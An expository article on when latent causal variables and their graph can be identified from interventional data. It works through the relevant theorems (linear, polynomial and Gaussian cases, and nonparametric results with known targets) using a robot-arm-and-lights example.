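# Identifying latent causal variables from interventions without linear or Gaussian assumptions

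## What does it mean to identify a latent causal model?

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover hidden causal variables, and the graph of causes and effects among them, from high-dimensional measurements such as images or gene expression profiles. It grew out of causal discovery, which infers the same kind of graph from variables that researchers have already chosen and measured. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), which reviews both fields, points out that when the variables are hidden, one must find out which latent coordinates the observations distinguish before asking which latent variable causes another.

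Most results in the field are theorems about identifiability. A feature of a model is identifiable if any two models that produce the same distribution of observations also share that feature. This definition assumes unlimited data, so an algorithm can still fail to recover an identifiable feature from a finite sample. If a feature is not identifiable, more samples and better optimisation do not help.

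### The parts of the model

A small simulated world from *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) is a useful running example. A robot arm moves among several touch-sensitive lights connected by a circuit. A light is more likely to be on if the arm presses its button or if the lights that feed into it are on. A fixed camera turns each scene into a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers. The arm's position and the brightness of each light determine nearly everything that varies between images. The task is to recover these few quantities, and the causal links between them, from the images.

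Write Z = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) for the hidden quantities and X for the image. A latent causal model is a directed acyclic graph G over the Zs together with one conditional distribution, or mechanism, for each variable given its parents in the graph. The joint density is the product of the mechanisms:

p(z) = p₁(z₁ | pa₁) · p₂(z₂ | pa₂) · … · pₙ(zₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Zᵢ. If the only variables are the arm's position Z₁ and one light's brightness Z₂, the graph is Z₁ → Z₂ and the product is p₁(z₁) · p₂(z₂ | z₁). We can also write each variable as a function of its parents and its own noise term, Zᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ), where the noise terms are independent of one another. This independence assumption rules out any further hidden cause that acts on two of the Zs.

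The mixing function g turns the latent variables into the observations, X = g(Z). In the example, g represents the optics and rendering. An encoder h is a candidate for the inverse of g, and Ẑ = h(X) are the latent variables it estimates. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023), the central paper on this subject, assumes no functional form for g or the mechanisms, which is what "nonparametric" means here. It does require g to be smooth and one-to-one with a smooth inverse, and it assumes that the number n of latent variables is known. Invertibility is hard to do without because if the arm hides a light from the camera, a bright and a dark light give the same picture, and no function of the picture can distinguish them.

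An environment is one distribution of observations, in practice one dataset. All environments share g and G, but they differ because interventions have replaced some of the mechanisms. If an intervention acts on Z₂ alone, the density in that environment is the unchanged p₁(z₁) times a new factor. The analyst knows which dataset each image belongs to but usually does not know which variable the intervention changed.

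A perfect intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a distribution that doesn't depend on its parents. For example, cutting the wire between the button and the light and setting the brightness at random replaces p₂(z₂ | z₁) with p̃₂(z₂). A soft intervention changes the mechanism but may leave the dependence in place, as when somebody fits a weaker bulb that still responds to the button. In their survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) use "hard" only for interventions that fix a variable at a constant, and treat perfect interventions as the generalisation that allows randomness. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, call the random kind hard as well, and the identifiability literature mostly does the same.

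### Why one environment is not enough

Suppose every image comes from the undisturbed system. Even if the camera recorded Z directly, the data would not determine the direction of the arrow between z₁ and z₂ without further assumptions, because any joint density of two dependent variables factorises both ways, as p(z₁) · p(z₂ | z₁) and as p(z₂) · p(z₁ | z₂). When Z is hidden, the data do not determine the variables themselves either.

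The simplest demonstration has no causal arrows at all. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent standard normal variables. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

and it depends only on the distance from the origin. Now turn the plane through an angle θ:

Ẑ₁ = Z₁ cos θ − Z₂ sin θ
Ẑ₂ = Z₁ sin θ + Z₂ cos θ

Rotation preserves distances from the origin, so Ẑ₁ and Ẑ₂ are again independent standard normals. If g produces the images from Z, then a different mixing function, which undoes the rotation and then applies g, produces the same images from Ẑ. After a 45-degree rotation, each estimated variable combines the two true ones with weights of equal size, and the distribution of X cannot rule this solution out. Adding environments does not necessarily rule it out either. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) uses the same rotation to show that the false solution still fits every environment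 that intervenes only on other variables.

Normal distributions are a special case in linear independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers independent sources from linear mixtures of them. Because normal distributions are so symmetric, the sources are identifiable up to order and scale only if at most one of them is normal. With a nonlinear mixing function, other distributions have the same problem. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that extends the rotation to any independent sources with smooth densities. The method passes each source through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1. It then turns the uniform variables into standard normals, rotates them, and reverses the first two steps. The output has the same distribution as the original sources, but each output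 is a blend of several sources unless the rotation merely swaps or flips axes.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a theorem with the same implication. For any independent latent variables with a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps that preserve the distribution while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using methods designed to separate the factors. Random seeds and hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the good runs without the true labels.

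Another method, the Darmois construction, uses only the observations and needs no knowledge of the sources. With two observed coordinates, it sets Y₁ to the cumulative probability of X₁, and Y₂ to the cumulative probability of X₂ given X₁. Y₁ and Y₂ are then independent and uniform, whatever the distribution of X. Reversing the order of the coordinates generally gives a different pair of "sources". Gresele and colleagues note that the construction works even when the true latent variables are not independent. Independence among an encoder's outputs is therefore not evidence that it has recovered the true latent variables.

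That last point bites hardest when there is a causal structure to find. Let the arm and the light follow

Z₁ = U₁
Z₂ = 2Z₁ + U₂

with U₁ and U₂ independent. The true account has latent variables Z, the graph Z₁ → Z₂ and the mixing function g. A rival account takes U₁ and U₂ themselves as the latent variables, draws no arrow between them, and folds the two equations above into the mixing function, so that X = g(U₁, 2U₁ + U₂). Both accounts give the same images with the same frequencies. von Kügelgen and colleagues call the rival the "spurious ICA solution", and it exists for every latent causal model in which the step from noise terms to causal variables is invertible. In the example its second variable is U₂ = Z₂ − 2Z₁, the light's brightness relative to what the arm's position would lead one to expect. That is a perfectly coherent quantity, and for some purposes a useful one. It is just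 not a thing that somebody with a screwdriver can set on its own.

Interventions can separate the two accounts. If a perfect intervention removes the arrow from Z₁ to Z₂ and draws Z₂ at random, independently of Z₁, the rival's variables Z₁ and Z₂ − 2Z₁ have covariance −2 · Var(Z₁). But the rival's graph is empty, so changing one mechanism should leave its variables independent, and the new data therefore rule it out. Some interventions fit both accounts. A perfect intervention on Z₁ does, because it only changes the distribution of U₁. So does a soft intervention on Z₂ that keeps the rule "twice Z₁ plus noise" and changes only the noise, which is why von Kügelgen and colleagues use only perfect interventions. Ruling out every rival is much harder than ruling out this one. With two latent variables, one perfect intervention on each plus undisturbed data is enough, given a condition that excludes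 coincidences between mechanisms. With any number of variables, two distinct perfect interventions on each are enough.

### What counts as success

The realistic goal is to recover the latent causal model up to the numbering and scale of its variables. The numbering is arbitrary because nobody observes the variables, and the scale of each one is arbitrary because the unknown g can absorb any rescaling. A theorem of this kind therefore cannot recover the arm's position in centimetres.

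Formally, a candidate consists of an encoder h and a graph G′, and one judges them together. The candidate is equivalent to the truth if there is a reordering π of the variables and, for each variable, a smooth invertible function φᵢ of one real number with a smooth inverse, such that

Ẑ_π(i) = φᵢ(Zᵢ) for every i

and Zᵢ → Zⱼ is an arrow of G exactly when Ẑ_π(i) → Ẑ_π(j) is an arrow of G′. If the assumptions of a theorem force every candidate that fits all the environments to be equivalent to the truth in this sense, researchers call the latent variables and graph identified up to permutation and reparametrisation.

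The same reordering has to work for both the variables and the arrows. The definition therefore rules out an encoder that separates arm from light perfectly but is paired with a graph in which the light moves the arm, as well as a correct graph attached to variables that mix the true ones. Brehmer and colleagues give an example of two equivalent descriptions, using a row of stones that topple one another. One description records whether the first, second and third stone from the front is standing, and the other records whether the first, second and third stone from the back has fallen. They order and code the stones differently but describe the same causal system. When the graph has no arrows, the definition reduces to the standard target of nonlinear ICA.

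When this target can't be achieved, there are weaker ones. Under affine equivalence, the estimated variables can be any invertible linear transformation of the true ones, plus a shift, which leaves arm and light mixed. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) discusses both variable-by-variable recovery and blockwise recovery, which finds groups of variables but leaves the variables within each group entangled.

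Could more interventions fix the scale as well? Von Kügelgen and colleagues show in their Proposition 3.1 that they could not, and the argument is short enough to give. Leave the reordering aside and take the two-variable case. Let Ẑ₁ = φ₁(Z₁) and Ẑ₂ = φ₂(Z₂), and let ψ₁ and ψ₂ be the inverse functions. By the rule for changing variables in a density, the mechanism of Ẑ₂ is

q₂(ẑ₂ | ẑ₁) = p₂(ψ₂(ẑ₂) | ψ₁(ẑ₁)) · |ψ₂′(ẑ₂)|

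Now suppose an intervention on Z₂ replaces p₂ with an arbitrary p̃₂. Substituting p̃₂ into the same formula gives a valid new mechanism q̃₂ for Ẑ₂, while the mechanism of Ẑ₁ is unchanged. The rescaled model therefore fits the new dataset exactly, with an intervention on the same single variable. If p̃₂ does not depend on Z₁, then q̃₂ does not depend on Ẑ₁, so a perfect intervention stays perfect. The same argument holds for any number of variables and any set of targets, so the rescaled model explains every interventional dataset as simply as the original does, however many are collected.

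The proposition gives an upper limit on what can be identified, but doesn't guarantee that a method can reach that limit. It also assumes that interventional data are the only source of information. Someone who also reads the arm's position off a ruler in a few dozen images could begin to determine the scale.

### Separate samples and counterfactual pairs

The datasets so far contain different scenes. One holds images of the undisturbed system and another holds images taken after somebody cut a wire, but no image in the first is paired with one in the second. Such data are interventional, and they describe populations. A counterfactual pair shows the same unit before and after the intervention, with everything else held fixed, including the noise. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) sorts identification results along the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation",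 with observational data on the first rung, interventional data on the second and counterfactual data on the third.

Brehmer and colleagues work with counterfactual data, the third rung of the causal ladder. Their model draws all the noise terms, computes the latent variables and renders an image. It then picks one variable at random, or none, and redraws it from a distribution that does not depend on its parents. It keeps every other noise term, recomputes the downstream variables and renders a second image. They prove that, for any graph over any number of real-valued variables, the distribution of image pairs identifies the variables and the graph up to permutation and reparametrisation if every variable is sometimes the target. The analyst does not need to know which variable was the target.

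Pairs help because of their geometry. A pair of latent states lives in a space of 2n dimensions, but once the first state and the target are given, only one more number is free to vary. The pairs for each target therefore lie on their own surface of n + 1 dimensions, and any model that fits the pairs must group them by surface in the same way. Separate samples lack this structure, so one can only compare the densities of the two sets of points. Von Kügelgen and colleagues name this lack of correspondence between observations as one of the main challenges for their proofs, and their theorem for any number of variables uses two interventions on each variable, where Brehmer and colleagues need one. Pairs make identification easier, but the final ambiguity is the same in both cases, and the scale of the variables remains undetermined.

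On the simulated robot-arm images, the method of Brehmer and colleagues, which uses these pairs, scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure of how well the estimated variables separate the true ones, and it found the correct graph. A comparable model that assumed independent variables scored 0.34 and got five edges wrong. In a separate test, the method worked reliably with up to about ten variables. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, a case the theorem does not cover.

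Such pairs are hard to get outside a simulator. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark built on photo-realistic scenes, calls the shared-noise assumption a perfect counterfactual, "largely lacking in nature", but somewhat plausible for a robot that deliberately keeps almost everything still while it moves one object. Brehmer and colleagues concede that realistic video is unlikely to match their setting exactly. In biology, standard single-cell sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after switching off a gene. It is easy, however, to get two dishes of cells, one treated and one untreated. This difference in availability is the main reason for wanting theorems that need only interventional data.

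Some of those theorems involve "paired" or coupled environments. Two environments are coupled if the analyst knows that both involve an intervention on the same variable, but not which variable it is. Unlike counterfactual pairs, the samples in coupled environments are not matched.

### Faithfulness, score functions and measures of recovery

Many of the proofs that recover a graph from a distribution assume faithfulness, which means that the distribution has no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies. This rules out exact cancellation. Suppose Z₂ = 2Z₁ + U₂ and Z₃ = 3Z₂ − 6Z₁ + U₃. The effect of Z₁ on Z₃ is 2 × 3 = 6 through Z₂ and −6 directly, so Z₁ and Z₃ are independent despite the arrow between them. Coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution cancel like this with probability zero, so the assumption is usually considered mild. It is less mild in practice,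 because nobody can check it directly on hidden variables. Varıcı and colleagues show that the two-intervention setting doesn't require it when undisturbed data are available.

The score function of a density p is the gradient of its logarithm, s(z) = ∇ log p(z). For a standard normal, it is −z. The joint density of the latent variables is a product of mechanisms, so its logarithm is a sum. When an intervention replaces one mechanism, all the other terms cancel in the difference between the new score and the old. This difference can be nonzero only in the coordinates of the intervened variable and its parents. An encoder that mixes the latent variables will in general spread the difference over more coordinates, so an algorithm can search for the encoder that makes it sparse.

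Experiments need numbers for how close an estimate comes, and two are standard. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each true latent variable with one estimated variable and averages the absolute correlations, using the matching that gives the highest average:

MCC = max over π of (1/n) · Σᵢ |corr(Zᵢ, Ẑ_π(i))|

A value of 1 is perfect. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the edge errors in the estimated graph, and 0 is perfect.

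Neither measures exactly what the definition of identification requires. If two latent variables have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, which is not unusual when one causes the other, an encoder that returns 2Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₁ + 2Z₂ has an MCC of 0.99, even though both outputs mix the two variables. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that MCC approaches 1 for entangled encoders as the latent variables become strongly correlated. In their controlled tests, such false positives reached 0.97. MCC can also be too low. If Z is standard normal and the encoder returns Z + Z³, it has fully identified Z under the definition, but the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is only 0.85. Rank (Spearman) correlation is 1 in that case, so it matters which of the two an experiment uses.

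Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, show numerically that an estimated graph can have an SHD of zero even when the learned variables are entangled, and they advise against interpreting SHD without also checking the variables. They also illustrate how causal dependence makes such checks harder to interpret. In one of their simulations, a well-trained encoder that captured only Z₁ still reached R² values (the share of variance explained) of 0.75 and 0.80 for two other latent variables, because those variables were statistically related to Z₁. An encoder that blends several variables can also predict each of them well, so high R² values don't distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, an MCC near 1 is weak evidence that an estimator has separated strongly dependent latent variables.

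## What can be proved when part of the model is linear, Gaussian or polynomial?

Most of the 2022 and 2023 results for separate (unpaired) interventional samples restrict the mixing function g, the mechanisms among the latent variables, or both. Their proofs first use the restriction to show that any encoder that fits the data outputs a linear transformation of the true latent variables, perhaps with a shift. They then use the interventions to remove as much of the remaining linear mixing as possible.

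### Linear mixing

If g is linear, the first half of the plan is already done. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) assumes that X = GZ for an unknown matrix G that loses no information, and that each latent variable is a linear function of its parents plus noise. The arm and light from the previous section fit this model, with Z₁ = U₁, Z₂ = 2Z₁ + U₂ and both noise variances equal to 1.

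The proof works with precision matrices, which are inverses of covariance matrices. Writing a semicolon between rows, the precision matrix of (Z₁, Z₂) in undisturbed data is Θ₀ = (5, −2; −2, 1). Suppose one intervention reduces the variance of the arm's position to 1/4, and another cuts the wire and draws the light's brightness independently with variance 1. The changes in the precision matrix are

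arm: Θ₁ − Θ₀ = (3, 0; 0, 0)
light: Θ₂ − Θ₀ = (−4, 2; 2, 0)

The arm's matrix has rank 1 and the light's has rank 2. In general, a precision matrix is a sum with one term per mechanism, and an intervention replaces one term. The difference between the precision matrices before and after the intervention therefore has rank 1 if the target has no parents and rank 2 if it does. Linear mixing preserves these ranks, so the analyst can compute them from the covariances of X.

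The rank-1 difference also identifies the arm itself, because its rows are all multiples of the one linear function of X that returns Z₁ up to scale. The light's difference only shows that the light is some combination aZ₁ + bZ₂. In the data from the perfect intervention on the light, the true Z₂ is uncorrelated with Z₁, while the covariance of aZ₁ + bZ₂ with Z₁ is a · Var(Z₁), so a must be 0. With more variables, the algorithm finds those without parents, projects them out, and looks for rank 1 again in what remains. One perfect intervention on each variable, together with undisturbed data, therefore identifies the variables and the graph up to order and scale. The argument uses only covariances, so the noise need not be normal.

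The analyst can recover much less from soft interventions. If the light still responds to the arm, Z₂ + cZ₁ fits every dataset as well as Z₂ does, for any c. Squires and colleagues show that the analyst can still recover which variables are ancestors of which, but cannot tell the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ from the same chain with an extra arrow Z₁ → Z₃. Even recovering the ancestors requires each intervention on a variable with parents to change more than that variable's noise variance.

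They also show that one intervention per variable is necessary in the worst case. If a variable has parents but no children and is never intervened on, a rival model can replace it with its noise term, as the spurious ICA solution does for every variable, and still fit every dataset. In other cases, fewer interventions can reveal part of the model. If the only intervention is on the light, for example, the rank-2 difference reveals the arrow from the arm, although preliminary computations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the coefficients and G stay undetermined. When researchers observe the causal variables directly, the worst case requires n − 1 interventions, one fewer than when the variables are hidden.

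*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varıcı and colleagues, 2023) keeps the linear mixing but drops the linear latent model. A normal distribution with mean zero has the score function −Θz, so two scores differ by −(Θₖ − Θ₀)z, and score differences can replace precision-matrix differences when the mechanisms are nonlinear. Under linear mixing, one fixed matrix relates the scores of X to those of Z at every point, so an analyst can pool score differences from across the data and study the directions they span. One perfect intervention per variable again recovers the variables up to order and scale.

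### Polynomial mixing

Pixels are not linear functions of a robot arm's position. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* allows g to be a polynomial of known finite degree and shows that this problem reduces to the linear one. The proof counts degrees. Take one latent variable z and three observed coordinates, each a quadratic in z:

X = G · (1, z, z²)

where G is a 3 × 3 matrix of coefficients with full rank. Suppose a candidate also reproduces X with a quadratic, in its own variable ẑ. Because G has full rank, one can solve for z and z² separately, and each comes out as a polynomial of degree at most two in ẑ. But if z contained a ẑ² term, z² would contain ẑ⁴. So z is a constant plus a multiple of ẑ. The same argument works for any number of variables and any degree, and the only thing it asks of the latent distribution is that its support, the set of values with positive density,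 contains a small ball. The causal graph plays no part.

The full-rank condition requires at least as many observed coordinates as the polynomial has possible terms. A cubic in ten latent variables has 286 possible terms. Images usually have more coordinates than that, but the number of terms grows quickly with the degree. An extension to polynomials with few nonzero terms requires fewer coordinates.

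A do-intervention fixes a variable at a constant, which flattens the support in one direction. Suppose the light (Z₂) is held at a fixed brightness and some encoder output is required to be constant in that dataset. By the degree argument, the output is aZ₁ + bZ₂ + c. The arm (Z₁) still moves, so the output can be constant only if a = 0, which leaves bZ₂ + c. One do-intervention per variable is therefore enough to recover every variable up to order, shift and scale. The theorem allows causal cycles, as long as the remaining variables can still vary in every direction.

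Other interventions can change the shape of the latent variables' joint support. Let Z₁ and U₂ both be uniform between −1 and 1. In undisturbed data, the light ranges from −3 to −1 when the arm is at one end and from 1 to 3 when it is at the other, so the support is a slanted band. If a perfect intervention draws the light uniformly from −3 to 3, the support becomes a rectangle. An affine encoder that mixes arm and light turns this rectangle into a slanted parallelogram. Requiring the encoder's outputs to have a rectangular support therefore rules out such mixing. The arm and light may still be statistically dependent, provided that every brightness remains possible at every arm position, so some soft interventions work too.

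In larger graphs, this condition usually separates groups of variables rather than single ones, because the target's descendants still depend on it. But if every pair of latent variables has rectangular support in the undisturbed data, the variables can be identified up to order, shift and scale without interventions, even when they are dependent. This result requires bounded variables and relies on the edges of the distribution, where a finite sample has the fewest points. Causal dependence also often makes the support non-rectangular, as the slanted band shows.

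In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023) study soft interventions that leave no such mark. They start from the same degree argument but compare distributions instead of supports. With one intervention per variable, the distribution of a variable without parents changes only in the dataset that targets it, so they look for a linear combination of the encoder's outputs whose distribution changes in exactly one dataset. After finding all such combinations, they repeat the search for the next variables in the causal order.

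The search can go wrong in a linear model. Suppose one intervention shifts the arm's position by a constant and another shifts the light's brightness by a constant. Z₂ − 2Z₁ equals U₂, so the arm's intervention doesn't affect it. In a rival model, U₂ can therefore be the cause and Z₂ its effect, which reverses the order of the two intervention targets. Zhang and colleagues exclude this with a stronger form of faithfulness. Roughly, an intervention must change the distribution of the target's nearest children even after adding any linear combination of the target's non-descendants. A linear mechanism always violates this condition, since subtracting the parents' contribution leaves only noise. A nonlinear mechanism can satisfy it. For example, if Z₂ has mean Z₁² given Z₁ and an intervention changes the variance of Z₁, the mean of Z₂ + cZ₁ changes for every value of c.

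Under this condition, one soft intervention per variable is enough to recover the ancestral relations. If, in addition, no linear combination of variables can hide a direct arrow, the whole graph can be recovered. So the graph can be easier to recover with nonlinear mechanisms than with linear ones. The variables themselves stay mixed, because Z₂ + cZ₁ fits the data as well as Z₂ does. But Zhang and colleagues prove that the model still predicts the distribution of X under unseen combinations of the interventions, provided the combined interventions have different targets.

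### General mixing with a linear Gaussian latent model

In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) instead assume that the latent variables follow a linear model with normal noise, and require only that the mixing function g be smooth and invertible. Each intervention targets one latent variable and may change its coefficients, noise variance or mean, but may not add parents.

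Take any encoder h that fits all the datasets, and let φ(z) = h(g(z)) be the map from the true latent variables to the estimated ones. Let pₖ be the true latent density in environment k, and qₖ the density that the candidate model assigns to its own variables. By the rule for changing variables,

pₖ(z) = qₖ(φ(z)) · |det J(z)|

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of φ. The determinant is unknown and may be very complicated, but it is the same in every environment because g and h are. Dividing by the same equation for the undisturbed data (k = 0) and taking logarithms removes it:

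log pₖ(z) − log p₀(z) = log qₖ(φ(z)) − log q₀(φ(z))

The logarithm of a normal density is a quadratic polynomial, so the left side is quadratic in z and the right side is quadratic in φ(z). The rest of the proof shows that this leaves no room for a nonlinear φ. (A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart estimates the same log-ratio, which is the basis of Buchholz and colleagues' own algorithm.)

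The arm and light show how. With the same two interventions as before, the log-ratios are

arm: −(3/2)z₁² + log 2
light: 2z₁² − 2z₁z₂

To keep the algebra short, this argument covers only candidates whose interventions don't change the means. One of the candidate's two variables has no parents, and the log-ratio for the dataset that targets it must have the form aẑ² + constant, which has either a largest or a smallest value. The light's log-ratio has neither, since at z₁ = 1 it takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values as z₂ varies. The candidate therefore cannot treat the light as parentless, which excludes every model without an arrow.

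So the candidate's parentless variable is the target of the arm's dataset, and

a · φ₁(z)² + constant = −(3/2)z₁² + log 2

Since φ₁ takes every real value, both sides have the same maximum, so the constants are equal. Then φ₁(z)² is a multiple of z₁². Because φ₁ is continuous and takes both signs, φ₁(z) = cz₁ for some nonzero c.

For the light, the candidate's log-ratio is a quadratic in φ₁ and φ₂. Substituting cz₁ for φ₁ and completing the square gives an equation of the form

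(φ₂(z) + a multiple of z₁)² = a quadratic in z₁ and z₂

The function inside the brackets, call it f, must be linear. Suppose, for example, that f² = z₁² + z₂². Then f equals r or −r at every point on the circle of radius r, and because f is continuous, it keeps the same sign all the way round. Since f equals ±r only on that circle, it never takes one of the two values, which contradicts the requirement that f take every real value. The same argument excludes every quadratic except the square of a single linear function. If the φ₂² term vanishes, dividing by z₁ shows directly that φ₂ is linear.

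Now φ₂ = az₁ + bz₂, so the argument from linear mixing applies. The perfect intervention on the light must make the candidate's two variables uncorrelated, so a = 0, and both variables are identified up to scale. With n variables, the proof takes them one at a time in the candidate's causal order and shows that each coordinate of φ is linear if the earlier ones are. Buchholz and colleagues then apply the theorem of Squires and colleagues to the remaining linear problem. One perfect intervention per variable recovers everything up to order and scale. Soft interventions recover the ancestral relations if none of them changes only the noise.

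Buchholz and colleagues also tested their assumptions by constructing counterexamples.

**Missing targets.** Without interventions, the rotation of two independent standard normals from the previous section can use an angle that varies with the distance from the origin. The map is then nonlinear, so the first half of the plan fails. In general, n − 2 interventions are too few to guarantee that φ is linear. They leave open whether n − 1 would be enough, but full recovery needs n in the worst case anyway, by the result of Squires and colleagues.

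If every intervention is a pure noise intervention, meaning that it changes only the mean or variance of a noise term, the spurious ICA solution fits the data, and so does a linear model with any other acyclic graph. The coefficients in such a model can be arbitrary because its mixing function can compensate for them.

**Do-interventions** are enough for identification when the mixing is polynomial, but not for general nonlinear mixing. Suppose one dataset fixes Z₁ at 0 and another fixes Z₂ at 0, so the interventional data lie on the two axes. A map can leave all points near the axes unchanged and move points inside a quadrant while preserving the normal density. Every dataset then has the same distribution as before, so the data cannot rule this map out. The map cannot be a polynomial, because a polynomial that is the identity near the axes is the identity everywhere.

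With uniform noise, the causal graph may not be identifiable. Buchholz and colleagues give an example with two independent variables, each uniform between −1 and 1, and two perfect interventions that widen one or the other to the range −3 to 3. A model with an arrow from the first variable to the second gives the same three distributions of X. The proof relies on curvature in the log-ratio of densities, but the log-ratio of two uniform densities is constant wherever both are positive. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that noise with positive density everywhere would not be sufficient for identification either.

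The Gaussian assumption is restrictive when there are several environments. A single g has to make the latent variables normal in every environment at once, and the log-ratios between the environments must be quadratic in those variables. A light that is either on or off, for example, doesn't meet these conditions. Buchholz and colleagues argue that the assumption doesn't reduce representational power, because a flexible g can turn normal variables into almost any distribution, but this argument only holds for one dataset at a time.

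The table collects the results. "Full" means that the variables and the graph are identified up to order and scale.

| Source | Mixing | Latent model | Interventions | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect per variable | Full |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft per variable, not noise-only | Ancestral relations |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Linear | General | One perfect per variable | Full |
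| *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* | Polynomial | General, cycles allowed | One do-intervention per variable | Variables, up to order, shift and scale |
| *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* | Polynomial | Bounded, pairwise rectangular supports | None | Variables, up to order, shift and scale |
| Zhang and colleagues | Polynomial | General, with stronger faithfulness | One soft per variable | Ancestral relations; the graph under a further condition |
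| Buchholz and colleagues | General | Linear Gaussian | One perfect per variable | Full |
| Buchholz and colleagues | General | Linear Gaussian | One soft per variable, not noise-only | Ancestral relations |

### What each proof loses without its restriction

Without linear mixing, the precision matrices of X no longer have a simple relation to those of Z, and their ranks can't be used to tell which latent variables have parents. Score differences still transform by a matrix at any single point, but the matrix varies from point to point, so one cannot pool the directions they span at different points.

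If g is not polynomial, the degree-counting argument no longer applies, and the encoder's output can be any invertible function of the true variables. Requiring one output to be constant under a do-intervention then constrains that function only on the thin slice of the space where the intervened variable takes its fixed value. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* proves that many do-interventions on the same variable, each at a different value, restore approximate identification. In its experiments on rendered images of two balls, the MCC rose from between 0.33 and 0.43 with one do-intervention per variable to between 0.81 and 0.88 with nine.

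Buchholz and colleagues explain why the polynomial theorems don't carry over to general functions, even though polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Suppose the true function is a general g, but a wrong function also fits the data perfectly. Polynomials can approximate the wrong function as closely as they approximate g. The two polynomials then produce almost the same data from very different latent variables, so a theorem that separates them only when the fit is exact offers little help with real measurements. Preferring polynomials of low degree could pick out the right one, but only if the true function happens to be the simpler of the two.

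If the latent variables are not Gaussian, the log-ratios can have any shape, and the argument about squares and circles no longer applies. The equation between the log-ratios still holds, because the determinant cancels for any densities.

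## When is one intervention per variable enough without those assumptions?

A nonparametric proof can start from the same equation between log-ratios, but what replaces the quadratic polynomials depends on how much the analyst already knows. In the easiest case, the analyst knows the causal graph and which variable was intervened on in each dataset.

### Known graph and known targets

*Causal Component Analysis* treats this case as intermediate between ICA and causal representation learning. Its main theorem assumes observational data, one intervention on each variable, and densities that are differentiable and positive everywhere. If the interventions are perfect, every encoder that fits all the datasets recovers each variable up to an invertible rescaling. The order of the variables is also determined, because the intervention targets are known. If the interventions are soft, each estimated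 variable can still mix the true variable with its ancestors.

The arm and the light are enough to show the proof. Write p for the true densities, q for the candidate's, and a tilde for a mechanism after an intervention. Let ψ be the map from estimated values back to true ones, so Z = ψ(Ẑ). In the arm's dataset only the first mechanism changes. Dividing by the undisturbed density therefore leaves only the arm's mechanisms:

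q̃₁(ẑ₁) / q₁(ẑ₁) = p̃₁(z₁) / p₁(z₁), with z₁ = ψ₁(ẑ₁, ẑ₂)

The left side does not involve ẑ₂, so differentiating with respect to ẑ₂ gives

0 = (p̃₁/p₁)′(z₁) · ∂ψ₁/∂ẑ₂

If the first factor is not zero, the second must be zero. Then z₁ depends only on ẑ₁, and the matrix of partial derivatives of ψ is triangular.

The light's dataset does the rest. After the arm's terms cancel, the change-of-variables formula for that dataset becomes

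q̃₂(ẑ₂) = p̃₂(ψ₂(ẑ₁, ẑ₂)) · |∂ψ₂/∂ẑ₂|

For each fixed ẑ₁, then, the function that takes ẑ₂ to z₂ turns the distribution q̃₂ into p̃₂. Only two smooth invertible functions can do that, one that matches the quantiles in increasing order and one that matches them in reverse. Since ψ₂ varies continuously with ẑ₁, it cannot switch between the two, so it is the same function for every ẑ₁. The light's true brightness therefore depends on ẑ₂ alone. This step would fail for a soft intervention, because both distributions would still be conditional on the arm, so the required function could differ from one arm position to the next.

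The quantile argument also shows that if the experimenter knows the distribution from which the intervention drew the brightness, the scale is no longer arbitrary. The only remaining ambiguity is then whether the variable has been reversed.

With more variables, the proof applies the first step in causal order and the second in reverse order. It uses the graph only to get this order, so a fully connected graph with the right order would work as well as the true graph. *Causal Component Analysis* makes the same point about assuming a graph with too many arrows.

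The number of interventions matters more. Suppose that Z₂ = 2Z₁ + U₂ and that nobody intervenes on the light, Z₂. Another model can keep Ẑ₁ = Z₁ and set Ẑ₂ = Z₂ − 4Z₁ = −2Z₁ + U₂. This model has the correct graph and fits every possible intervention on the arm, Z₁, but in it the arm dims the light instead of brightening it. *Causal Component Analysis* uses a similar example to prove that n − 1 perfect interventions are not enough if the remaining variable has a parent. If the graph has no arrows, n − 1 are enough, because the variables are independent and this provides the constraint that the last intervention would otherwise provide.

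### Interventional discrepancy

The first step of the proof needed the ratio p̃₁/p₁ to have a nonzero derivative. *Causal Component Analysis* calls this condition interventional discrepancy. For each variable, the ratio of the new mechanism to the old one must have a nonzero derivative in that variable almost everywhere (except on a set of zero volume).

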